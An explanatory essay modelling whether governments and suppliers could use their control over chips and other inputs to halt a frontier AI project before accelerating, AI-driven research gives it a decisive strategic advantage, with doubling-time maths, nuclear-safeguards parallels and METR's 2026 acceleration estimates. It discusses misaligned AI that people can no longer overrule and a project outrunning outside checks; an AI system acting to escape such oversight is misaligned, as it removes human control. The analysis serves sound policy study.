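# Can Outside Powers Respond in Time? Race Models of Response Delay and Accelerating AI Growth

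## What is the race between outside response and AI growth?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems depend on other firms and on governments for much of what they use, including specialised chips, the machines that make those chips, electricity and building permits. Outsiders could therefore stop or slow an AI project by withholding something it needs. This power, called outside leverage, lasts only while the project depends on them. Race models are attempts to work out whether outsiders would use it soon enough. They compare how long outsiders take to use their leverage effectively with how long the project takes to stop needing what they supply.

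In the usual scenario, a leading project's AI systems have begun to do AI research. Better systems speed up this research, which produces better systems, so capability may grow faster than outsiders expect.

Outsiders could have several motives for stepping in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is mainly concerned with misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer overrule those systems. It also gives reasons that might persuade someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely. A rival state might strike first if it expects AI to undermine its deterrent. And if a private company builds a superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) and keeps it under control,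 perhaps one to ten individuals would hold unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

Their proposal relies heavily on the supply chain. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated industry, so governments could track new chips from the factory onwards. Chips that a project already owns are harder to deal with, but Scher and colleagues want inspectors to find those too, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which monitoring new production doesn't reduce. An embargo is limited in the same way, since a project cut off from new chips still has its old ones.

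### Four delays

Outside action takes effect at the end of a chain of events, and each link takes time.

- Detection is the time until some outsider with influence learns that the project's AI is improving unusually fast.
- Decision is the time this outsider then takes to conclude that it should act, and how.
- Coordination is the time it takes to bring in everyone else whose cooperation the action requires. If one supplier refuses an order and another fills it, the project has lost nothing.
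- Depletion is the time between the end of supplies and the moment the shortage constrains the project.

Together they make up the response lag, L:

L = detection + decision + coordination + depletion

L is the time from the start of the race until outside action actually constrains the project, so it does not end when an embargo is announced or when the last delivery is made. The window, T, is the time from the same start until outside leverage no longer works. The response comes in time if L is less than T.

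Adding the delays is correct only if each stage starts after the previous one ends. When stages run at the same time, only the longest one counts toward the total. Suppose detection takes 3 months, decision 4, coordination 6 and depletion 8. If the stages run in sequence, the total delay L is 21 months. If governments negotiate while each is still deciding, decision and coordination together take 6 months instead of 10, and L falls to 17. A government that then halved its own decision time would not reduce L further, because the negotiations would still take 6 months.

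When outsiders act in parallel, the response time also depends on how many of them are needed. An embargo that needs all five suppliers takes effect only once the slowest has joined. If any one of the five could stop the project alone, the response takes only as long as the fastest supplier needs to act. Much of the disagreement about whether outsiders could respond in time is probably about which case applies.

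Coordination also has to include the project's competitors, because outsiders who halt only one project mostly change who leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### What closes the window

Most authors treat the window as closing when a project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to prevail over everyone else combined. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means that a project has advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Outside powers could lose their leverage earlier, for instance if the project learned to make its own chips, so the moment it gains a decisive advantage is best treated as the latest the window could close.

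The growth required for such an advantage depends on the project's initial size. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold increase in productivity, and that a 10,000-fold increase would give it a modest fraction of world output. Another participant had objected that a project need not outweigh the whole economy if it dominates the right part of it, such as the armed forces.

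A 1,000-fold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, the standard example used below. By Christiano's yardstick, ten doublings are too few for a billion-dollar team, but they would bring a project that starts at a hundred billion dollars to roughly the scale of the world economy. Choosing ten therefore means assuming both the project's initial size and the strength it needs at the end.

Christiano also thought outsiders would be quick to use force. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated than to begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for very fast changes in capability, especially surprising ones, which he agreed with Bostrom could produce a decisive advantage.

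A lead may also fade by itself. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled two competing economies to find when economic feedback turns a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence into a lasting constraint on the rival. Its analysts warn that policymakers who misjudge which case they are in may overreact to a temporary lead or underestimate the conditions under which an early lead becomes permanent. A project can therefore be far ahead while outside powers still have time to respond.

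### Counting in doublings

The doubling time, D, is how long the chosen measure of capability takes to double. In the simplest case, D is constant. If D is 6 months, capability is twice its starting level after 6 months, four times after 12 and eight times after 18. After 60 months, it has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times its starting level. If a decisive advantage arrives at that point and leverage does not expire sooner, T is 60 months.

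During a lag of L months, the project's capability doubles L/D times. With a 12-month lag it doubles twice, so the project is four times as capable when the response takes effect as it was when the race began. It still has eight doublings, or 48 months, to go, so outsiders this slow win easily. They could take more than four years and still be in time, although by then the project would be several hundred times as capable as when they first had reason to worry about it.

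The comfortable margin depends on the 6-month doubling time. If the doubling time were a constant one month, ten doublings would take ten months, and a response with the same 12-month lag would come too late. With a doubling time of 1.2 months, the response would arrive at the same time as the tenth doubling.

Estimates of the real doubling time differ by more than that. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, summarises several well-known positions as doubling times for the world economy, not for AI capability. It attributes doubling times of weeks to months, once AI is mature, to the economist Robin Hanson, and of years or longer to a generic sceptic. Christiano expects growth to keep accelerating but to pass through complete doublings of about a year, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects no significant intermediate doublings.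 Almost any response would be fast enough if the sceptic is right, but almost none would be if Yudkowsky is. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the window for a response is shorter than a constant doubling time suggests, and a delay of a given length spans more doublings the later it occurs.

All these calculations need a starting point, and there are at least three candidates: the moment growth first accelerates, the first sign of it that an outsider could see, and the first alarm, when somebody with influence takes the sign seriously. Any of the three works if L and T both start from it. In the constant case, if the visible sign comes at month 12 and the alarm at month 18, the window is 60 months from the first acceleration, 48 from the visible sign and 42 from the alarm.

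Officials naturally date their response from the alarm, while forecasters date growth from its beginning, so it is easy to misjudge whether a response will arrive in time. Suppose the alarm comes 18 months after growth begins and everything after it takes 45 months. If the window is 60 months, that seems to leave 15 months to spare. But counted from the start of growth, the response arrives at month 63, three months late. The error equals the 18 months that passed before anyone took notice. Outsiders are worst placed to measure this part of the lag, since the first acceleration may be apparent only in hindsight.

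### Bostrom's lag argument

Bostrom's book contains the best-known early version of such a comparison, although the lag it considers is between rival projects. He used "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humanity's combined abilities, and distinguished fast takeoffs (minutes to days), moderate ones (months or years) and slow ones (decades or centuries). To see how far apart competitors tend to be, he looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War. The gap between the leader and the next country ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and was 49 months for the atomic bomb.

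If a takeoff is much shorter than the typical gap between projects, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If it is much longer, several projects go through it together and none gains a decisive lead. In between, either outcome is possible, and Bostrom showed with an example that an average speed can mislead. In the example, a takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months ahead of the next. Their takeoffs overlap, but the lead can still be decisive if most of the growth comes at the end. If a project needs nine months to reach the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three months for everything after that, the leader finishes at month 12 and its rival doesn't reach that point until month 15.

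The outside-response race has the same structure, but with the lag of suppliers and governments in place of the rival's lag. Bostrom also argued that in a slow takeoff, people could negotiate treaties and build new institutions. A moderate takeoff would leave time to apply existing systems but little time to create new ones, and in a fast takeoff everything would depend on preparations already in place.

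The most common objection to Bostrom's picture is that nobody will get that far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrased it as the claim that growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, that others will be only slightly behind, and that coalitions will form to offset the frontrunner's advantage. He argued that a decisive advantage is still possible under these conditions. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* said that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offered a repaired version, so the 2019 essay is weak support for his side. But the objection also has a gap. It predicts that outsiders will form coalitions, which protect anyone only if they act within the window, so anyone who relies on it needs to estimate the response delay, L.

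L may not shrink along with D. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a problem they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought and institutional schedules mostly do not. They illustrate it by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, wrote that if the Americans had had only twenty-four hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but still see human brains and institutional calendars as the bottleneck.

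### The nuclear precedent

The same problem arose in arms control long before AI. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator unless he also fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. A year later he asked, "after detection—what?", which Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, calls the fundamental question of arms control compliance. Detection is one of the four delays in the race.

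The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, later estimated the length of this window. Its "conversion time" for each kind of material is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal components of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state is well prepared and already has the factories, has tested the processes and has finished all the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed for transport and final assembly. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA held that, under these assumptions, detection times should roughly match conversion times, and it set goals for how soon inspectors should notice a large diversion.

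| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or unirradiated mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the less dangerous materials, the goal equals the upper end of the conversion time. For metal, the goal is much longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still learn of the diversion about three weeks after the components were ready. Deciding on a response would take more time.

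American law sets a stricter test, at least on paper. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials deciding whether to let another country reprocess spent fuel must give foremost weight to "timely warning". GAO, the audit office of Congress, told Senator John Glenn that this means warning of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a weapon. This test is the condition L < T with a safety margin, applied only to the warning. The U.S. Code also commits the United States to seek timely detection, timely dissemination of the news and timely implementation of agreed procedures, which is an early example of dividing the lag into stages.

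Analysts disagree about how much the warning standard achieved. GAO found the executive branch's interpretation of it legally permissible. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes the period from 1978 to 1996 as "20 years of systematic dismantling". If he is right, officials can relax a deadline of this kind even when the conversion times it is based on have not changed.

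The method carries over to AI fairly well. Analysts estimate how fast a well-prepared project could finish, then work back to the slowest response that would still be in time. Scher and colleagues apply the nuclear term "breakout time" to a country that abandons an AI agreement and races ahead. They concede that this time could be short while AI chips exist. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might extend it to a decade or more, lengthening T without changing L. They decide against that so that today's AI applications stay available, and rely instead on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

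The fixed quantities used in nuclear safeguards do not carry over to AI. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a bomb becomes possible, and the conversion times it published in 2022 are the same as those of 2001. No table for AI could stay valid that long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year, so the size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. The computation needed can also drop suddenly, as it did with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which by itself provided roughly two years' worth of such progress.

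Nuclear and AI projects also differ in their need for supplies. A state that has diverted enough plutonium has all the material it needs, so an embargo will not slow its conversion into a weapon. An AI project needs electricity, repairs and usually more chips throughout its growth. Cutting off these supplies gives outsiders a way to stop the project that nuclear inspectors lack after a diversion, but it adds a delay while the project uses up what it has.

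## How much time is left if each doubling comes faster than the last?

In the standard example, the first doubling takes 6 months (D), each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before (the shrink factor, s), and the tenth brings a decisive advantage. All ten doublings take just under 27 months, compared with 60 months if each took six. These are round numbers for illustration.

To find the total for n doublings, add them up. The first takes D, the second sD, the third s^2 × D, and so on:

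T = D + sD + s^2 × D + … + s^(n−1) × D

Multiplying both sides by s moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original line cancels everything except the first term and the last:

T − sT = D − s^n × D

T = D(1 − s^n)/(1 − s)

In the standard example, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes only 0.8 months. Since 0.8^10 is 0.107, all ten doublings take T = 6 × 0.893/0.2 = 26.8 months.

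If s is below 1, s^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total can never exceed D/(1 − s). Here that ceiling is 30 months. With a constant doubling time, every extra doubling that a decisive advantage required gave outsiders another six months. In the standard example, raising the requirement from ten doublings to twenty gives them less than three months in all. The shrink factor matters far more:

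| Shrink factor (s) | Months for ten doublings | Ceiling in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | none |
| 0.9 | 39.1 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 26.8 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 12 |

The four-stage response in the earlier example took 21 months with the stages in sequence, or 17 if governments negotiated while they were still deciding. Both would be in time at a shrink factor of 0.8, but only the 17-month response would be in time at 0.7.

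### What a month of delay costs

Solving the formula for n gives the number of doublings the project completes in t months, which in the standard example is ln(1 − t/30)/ln 0.8, where ln is the natural logarithm. The project therefore completes ln 0.6/ln 0.8 = 2.3 doublings during a 12-month lag and ln 0.2/ln 0.8 = 7.2 during a 24-month lag. It completes 4.9 of those 7.2 doublings in the second year, about twice as many as in the first. Its capability grows about fivefold in the first year and another thirtyfold in the second.

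At any point in the example, the next doubling takes a fifth of the time left before the ceiling. At the start, 30 months remain, so the next doubling takes 6 months. At month 12 it takes 3.6 months, and at month 24 it takes 1.2 months.

When each doubling comes faster than the last, it is easy to overestimate the time left. At month 12, the most recent doubling has taken 4.5 months. An official who expects the remaining 7.7 doublings to take 4.5 months each will think there are 35 months to go, when there are fewer than 15. A late alarm is also more harmful than it was with constant six-month doublings, because an alarm at month 18 now leaves less than nine months instead of 42.

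### Why doublings might get shorter

Suppose capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself:

dA/dt = k × A^p

When A has doubled, it grows 2^p times as fast, but it must grow by twice as much to double again. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^p times as long as the last, so s = 2^(1−p). If p is 1, s is 1 and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the ceiling date. The standard example corresponds to p = 1.32.

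The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains where such a power could come from. He starts from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the pace of research depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered. Two parameters describe the ways in which research disappoints:

- Lambda (λ), which is at most 1, captures researchers getting in each other's way. If it is 1, twice as many researchers working at once make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they are only about 1.6 times as fast.
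- Beta (β), which is above 0, captures ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before.

With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take longer than the last. In recent work on AI, however, A is the efficiency of AI systems that can do the research themselves, so when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This adds λ to the exponent, giving p = 1 + λ − β and s = 2^(β−λ). Each doubling is then faster than the last if λ is larger than β, meaning that the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder problems.

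*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates the same contest with a toy model. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The workforce is then two systems, and if the next doubling needs three papers, they write them in 1.5 months. If that ratio holds, each doubling takes 0.75 times as long as the last, and the ceiling is 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. If the second doubling instead needs six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In this model, a shrink factor of 0.8 means that each doubling needs 1.6 times as many papers as the last, while the workforce doubles.

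Small changes in these parameters have large effects. If each doubling still needs 1.6 times as much research as the last but λ is 0.7 instead of 1, the shrink factor rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and ten doublings take 56 months instead of 27. There isn't yet enough data to tell which case is closer to reality. For image recognition, Forethought estimates 1.4 software doublings for each doubling of cumulative research. Taken at face value, that implies a shrink factor of about 0.82, but the 90% range for the shrink factor is 0.67 to 1.19, which includes a fizzle, where each doubling takes longer than the last.

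### Solomonoff's infinity point

The idea of doublings that keep getting shorter is much older than current AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists matched the capacity of the human community, progress would double in speed, cutting the halving time to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial scientists, who would shorten the next halving further.

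He wrote this as two equations. The research community grows by the amount spent on AI computers times the computing power each dollar buys, and the growth rate of that computing power is proportional to the size of the community. Together, the equations imply that once the community is large, its speed of growth is roughly proportional to the square of its size (p = 2), so each doubling eventually takes half as long as the last.

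The date of what he called the "infinity point" depended on spending. With enough money to match the human community in one year at fixed prices, it came after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that money it came after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, after 21.51. Solving his equations exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. In this model, cutting a project's budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

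Ord gives a simpler version of the model, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. The ceiling formula gives 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years, which matches his figure.

Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought a hundredfold growth in capacity was very likely within the 11 years, which was enough for his purposes. In his equations, the project passes that level about six weeks before the infinity point. So the infinity point can be a good estimate of when a large but finite increase happens, even if growth stops following the curve soon afterwards.

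### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

Ord mainly argues that a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve reaches infinity, is harder to get than these models suggest. This is partly because the models make growth depend on A^p, which gives every faster-than-exponential curve an asymptote, while under other equations a curve can grow faster than an exponential without having one.

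Whether any of them has an asymptote depends on the total time the curve takes to climb through every level of A to infinity. If that total is finite, there is an asymptote. Ord shows that it is infinite when growth is proportional to A × log(A), even though this is faster than any exponential. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. The doubling time falls towards zero, but the shrink factor rises towards 1. Ord thinks growth like this could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the community grew. He concedes that in smooth equations of this kind it occupies only a narrow zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

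The zone becomes much wider once the model allows for the time that AI research takes. When an AI system finds a better training method, capability doesn't rise until somebody, or some system, builds the successor. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, a project completes only a finite number of loops by any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however fast the gains grow.

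An asymptote therefore requires two things. The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and the total gains must grow without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In Ord's example, a loop whose duration falls as 1/n has no asymptote, even if it multiplies A by 2^A every time. If the duration falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even when the nth loop adds only 1/n to A.

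Doubling time can hide this difference, because it combines how long a loop takes with how much it achieves. Suppose each loop takes three months, and successive loops bring one doubling, then two, four and eight. The doubling time falls from three months to less than two weeks. There is no asymptote, because every loop still takes three months. But the project passes ten doublings within its first year, well before the hyperbola in the standard example does. So ruling out an asymptote is not much comfort to outsiders. Ord makes the similar point that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still fit into each year.

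The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that checking new systems may take more resources over time, and that larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next. In the loop of three-month steps, for example, gains grow explosively while each step still takes three months.

### How short can the loop get?

If every loop in the standard example brings one doubling, the tenth takes about 25 days and the twentieth less than three days. Training a leading model from scratch took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A project could use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs, but those gains would then not make the model more capable.

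How much retraining slows the acceleration depends on how well the project prepares. Forethought's rough median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training runs have been getting shorter all along, retraining raises this to six, which changes the shrink factor from 0.87 to 0.89. With a first doubling of 6 months, ten doublings would then take 38 months instead of 35. In a very aggressive case, where the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, retraining lengthens the same ten doublings from 12 months to 20.

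Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much bigger delay. It assumes that training still takes 100 days when AI suddenly takes over all the research. In one typical run, retraining moves the asymptote from 8 months to 27, or only to 16 if initial training runs take 30 days. A surprise breakthrough would therefore leave the project with a slower loop than a gradual breakthrough would, which partly offsets the advantage of catching outsiders unprepared. Both models are rough, and they leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or prompts.

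Ord doubts that any project could bring its generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organises its own work. But these loops cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, and they would probably run out of gains quickly. At the slow end, designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking equipment takes decades.

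Once the generation time reaches a floor, the shape of growth depends on how much each loop adds. If each loop adds a fixed amount, capability rises in a straight line. If each loop adds a fixed proportion, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before AI did the research. Ord finds this exponential case quite plausible, and expects growth to flatten later as capability nears some limit. If the proportion added per loop keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential despite the floor.

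### Four curves compared

The following four curves all begin with a doubling time of 6 months. Only the hyperbola has an asymptote.

- The exponential keeps its 6-month doublings throughout, so ten take 60 months and twenty take 120.
- On the second curve the doubling time shrinks continuously, halving every 20.8 months. This interval makes it shrink at first by a fifth of a month per month, as in the standard example. Adding up the growth gives 5 × (e^(t/30) − 1) doublings after t months, so n doublings take 30 × ln(1 + n/5) months. That is 30 × ln 3 = 33.0 months for ten and 30 × ln 5 = 48.3 for twenty. It is a case of Ord's A × log(A).
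- The hyperbola is the standard example itself. Ten doublings take 26.8 months and twenty take 30 × (1 − 0.8^20) = 29.7.
- The last curve follows the hyperbola until its doublings reach a floor of 1.5 months. The first seven take 30 × (1 − 0.8^7) = 23.7 months. The eighth would take less than 1.5, so it and all later ones take exactly 1.5. Ten doublings take 23.7 + 3 × 1.5 = 28.2 months, and twenty take 23.7 + 13 × 1.5 = 43.2.

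| Curve | Doublings by month 18 | Months for 10 | Months for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.0 | 60 | 120 |
| Doubling time halves every 20.8 months | 4.1 | 33 | 48 |
| Hyperbolic | 4.1 | 27 | 30 |
| Hyperbolic with a 1.5-month floor | 4.1 | 28 | 43 |

The three accelerating curves reach ten doublings within about six months of each other, and each takes at most a little more than half as long as the exponential. The asymptote makes hardly any difference at that point, and the floor adds a month and a half. The hyperbola reaches twenty doublings 14 months before the version with a floor and more than 18 months before the second curve. The late part of the curve therefore matters only if the decisive level is many doublings away.

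By Christiano's yardstick, it is about ten doublings away for a project that starts at $100 billion, and about seventeen for a team that starts at $1 billion. The large project gets there in 27 to 33 months on the accelerating curves. The small team takes 29 months on the hyperbola, 39 with the floor and 44 on the second curve. Whether generation times have a floor therefore matters much more for a small team than for a company that already spends on the scale of a state.

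None of these curves levels off. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop growth, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, and some may lie far below the limits of intelligence itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. But a ceiling helps outsiders only if it lies below the level needed for a decisive advantage. For example, if a decisive advantage required ten doublings and growth stopped after eight, no one would gain that advantage, however slowly outsiders responded.

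### What early data can show

By month 18, all three accelerating curves have completed 4.1 doublings. An outsider who measured the project's capability perfectly at that date could not tell from that measurement whether the twentieth doubling was 12 or 30 months away.

Ord warns more generally that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless the analyst assumes a particular equation. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole course, because faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch. He thinks accelerating growth is still some evidence of an explosion, but limited. He also suggests watching how quickly and how far generation times can fall, and says governments might require leading companies to report them.

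Work on real data supports him. The AI evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to these data, including an exponential, faster-growing curves and one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well. The exponential reached a time horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, and one of the faster-growing curves reached it at the end of 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reached it. The analyst also tried a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the starting assumption.

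METR (2026) reports a similar problem with a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. Much like the shrink factor, one of the model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing its value can move the forecast arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data on the parameter.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted METR's data with an S-curve whose steepest point had already passed. They meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast. Their curve is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which appeared two months later and compared eight curves on four measures of capability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but several curves fitted well enough that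 Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, with models trained to reason step by step improving two to three times as fast as the others. That could mean the doubling time shortened once and then stayed constant. A single change can be just as serious for outsiders. If a project's doubling time fell from 6 months to 2.5 at the start and stayed there, it would complete ten doublings in 25 months, slightly sooner than in the standard example.

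Early data are more useful for judging whether a response can arrive in time than for judging whether growth is heading to infinity. At month 18, the tenth doubling is between 9 and 15 months away on the three accelerating curves, and 42 months away on the exponential. An outsider who knew only that growth was accelerating would know that a response needing another 18 months would be too late on all three accelerating curves. Even detecting acceleration, however, requires a measure that tracks what matters.

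### When an index goes to infinity

Some changes of measure leave the ceiling unchanged. Suppose an index rises with the square root of capability, so that it doubles once for every two doublings of A. In the standard example, its first doubling takes 6 + 4.8 = 10.8 months and its shrink factor is 0.8^2 = 0.64. The ceiling is 10.8/(1 − 0.64) = 30 months, the same as for A. Ord shows that even taking the logarithm of a measure leaves the date of an asymptote unchanged, although it can turn exponential growth into a straight line. For example, chess programs improve roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

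Other measures can go to infinity while ability stays limited. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. When the system stops making mistakes on a given kind of task, this time becomes infinite, but the share of correct answers has only reached 100%. METR's time horizon is similar. METR sees a good argument that an AI with general human-level ability would have an infinite time horizon. But Ord points out that an infinite time horizon wouldn't imply general human-level ability, because a system could complete every task of the kind tested and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

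He extends this doubt to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. On tasks without such checks, even unlimited effective compute might not take a system past human performance. A project could then go through ten doublings of effective compute, or any other number, and still be unable to prevail over everyone else. But if the few skills that decide a conflict are easy to check, the project could become able to prevail while a broader index still showed modest progress.

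## How fast is AI capability growing, and when would outside leverage expire?

The best evidence on how fast a real project is moving comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and gave METR access to internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

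### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

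Other ways of treating the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR therefore considers a wider range plausible than the interval for the index, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The 80% figure is the hardest to check because Anthropic also removed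 the reasons for it.

The estimate of how fast AI capability is growing depends heavily on unreleased models. Those models make it hard to maintain that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump at the model called Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

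Twice the pace means half the doubling time. What happens next depends on whether the pace stays there or keeps rising, and one year of data can't settle that. Applied to the standard example, METR's range gives these windows, counted from the moment the faster pace begins:

| Speed-up | Doubling time in months | Months for ten doublings at a constant pace | Months if each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last |
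|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 60 | 26.8 |
| 1.3 | 4.6 | 46 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 8.9 |

A 21-month response, like the one in the first example, would arrive in time if growth held steady at twice the old pace, but it would be too late if doubling times kept getting shorter, even at the bottom of METR's range.

### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its own forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first separated AI's contribution from other causes and estimated it as a 1.7-fold speed-up. This is close to 80% of a doubling, which is 2^0.8 = 1.74 if the causes multiply.

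This was far outside what the AI Futures Project had expected. In August it had reported that its forecasts had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Even under its most aggressive distribution at that time, Daniel Kokotajlo's, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had also put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. An SAR is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human AI researchers without any AI.

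All the forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks (a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI) will exist before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support the forecast. Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gives an SAR in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does gives late 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent, since they all extend recent trends and two use data from a single company.

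The forecasters also ran their existing model and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date for an SAR in those runs was February 2027. But the model had given that speed-up a very low probability, so these runs are outliers and still contain whatever error made the model wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach strong conclusions. Their forecast deserves weight mainly because the measured pace is high, and less because the selected runs support it.

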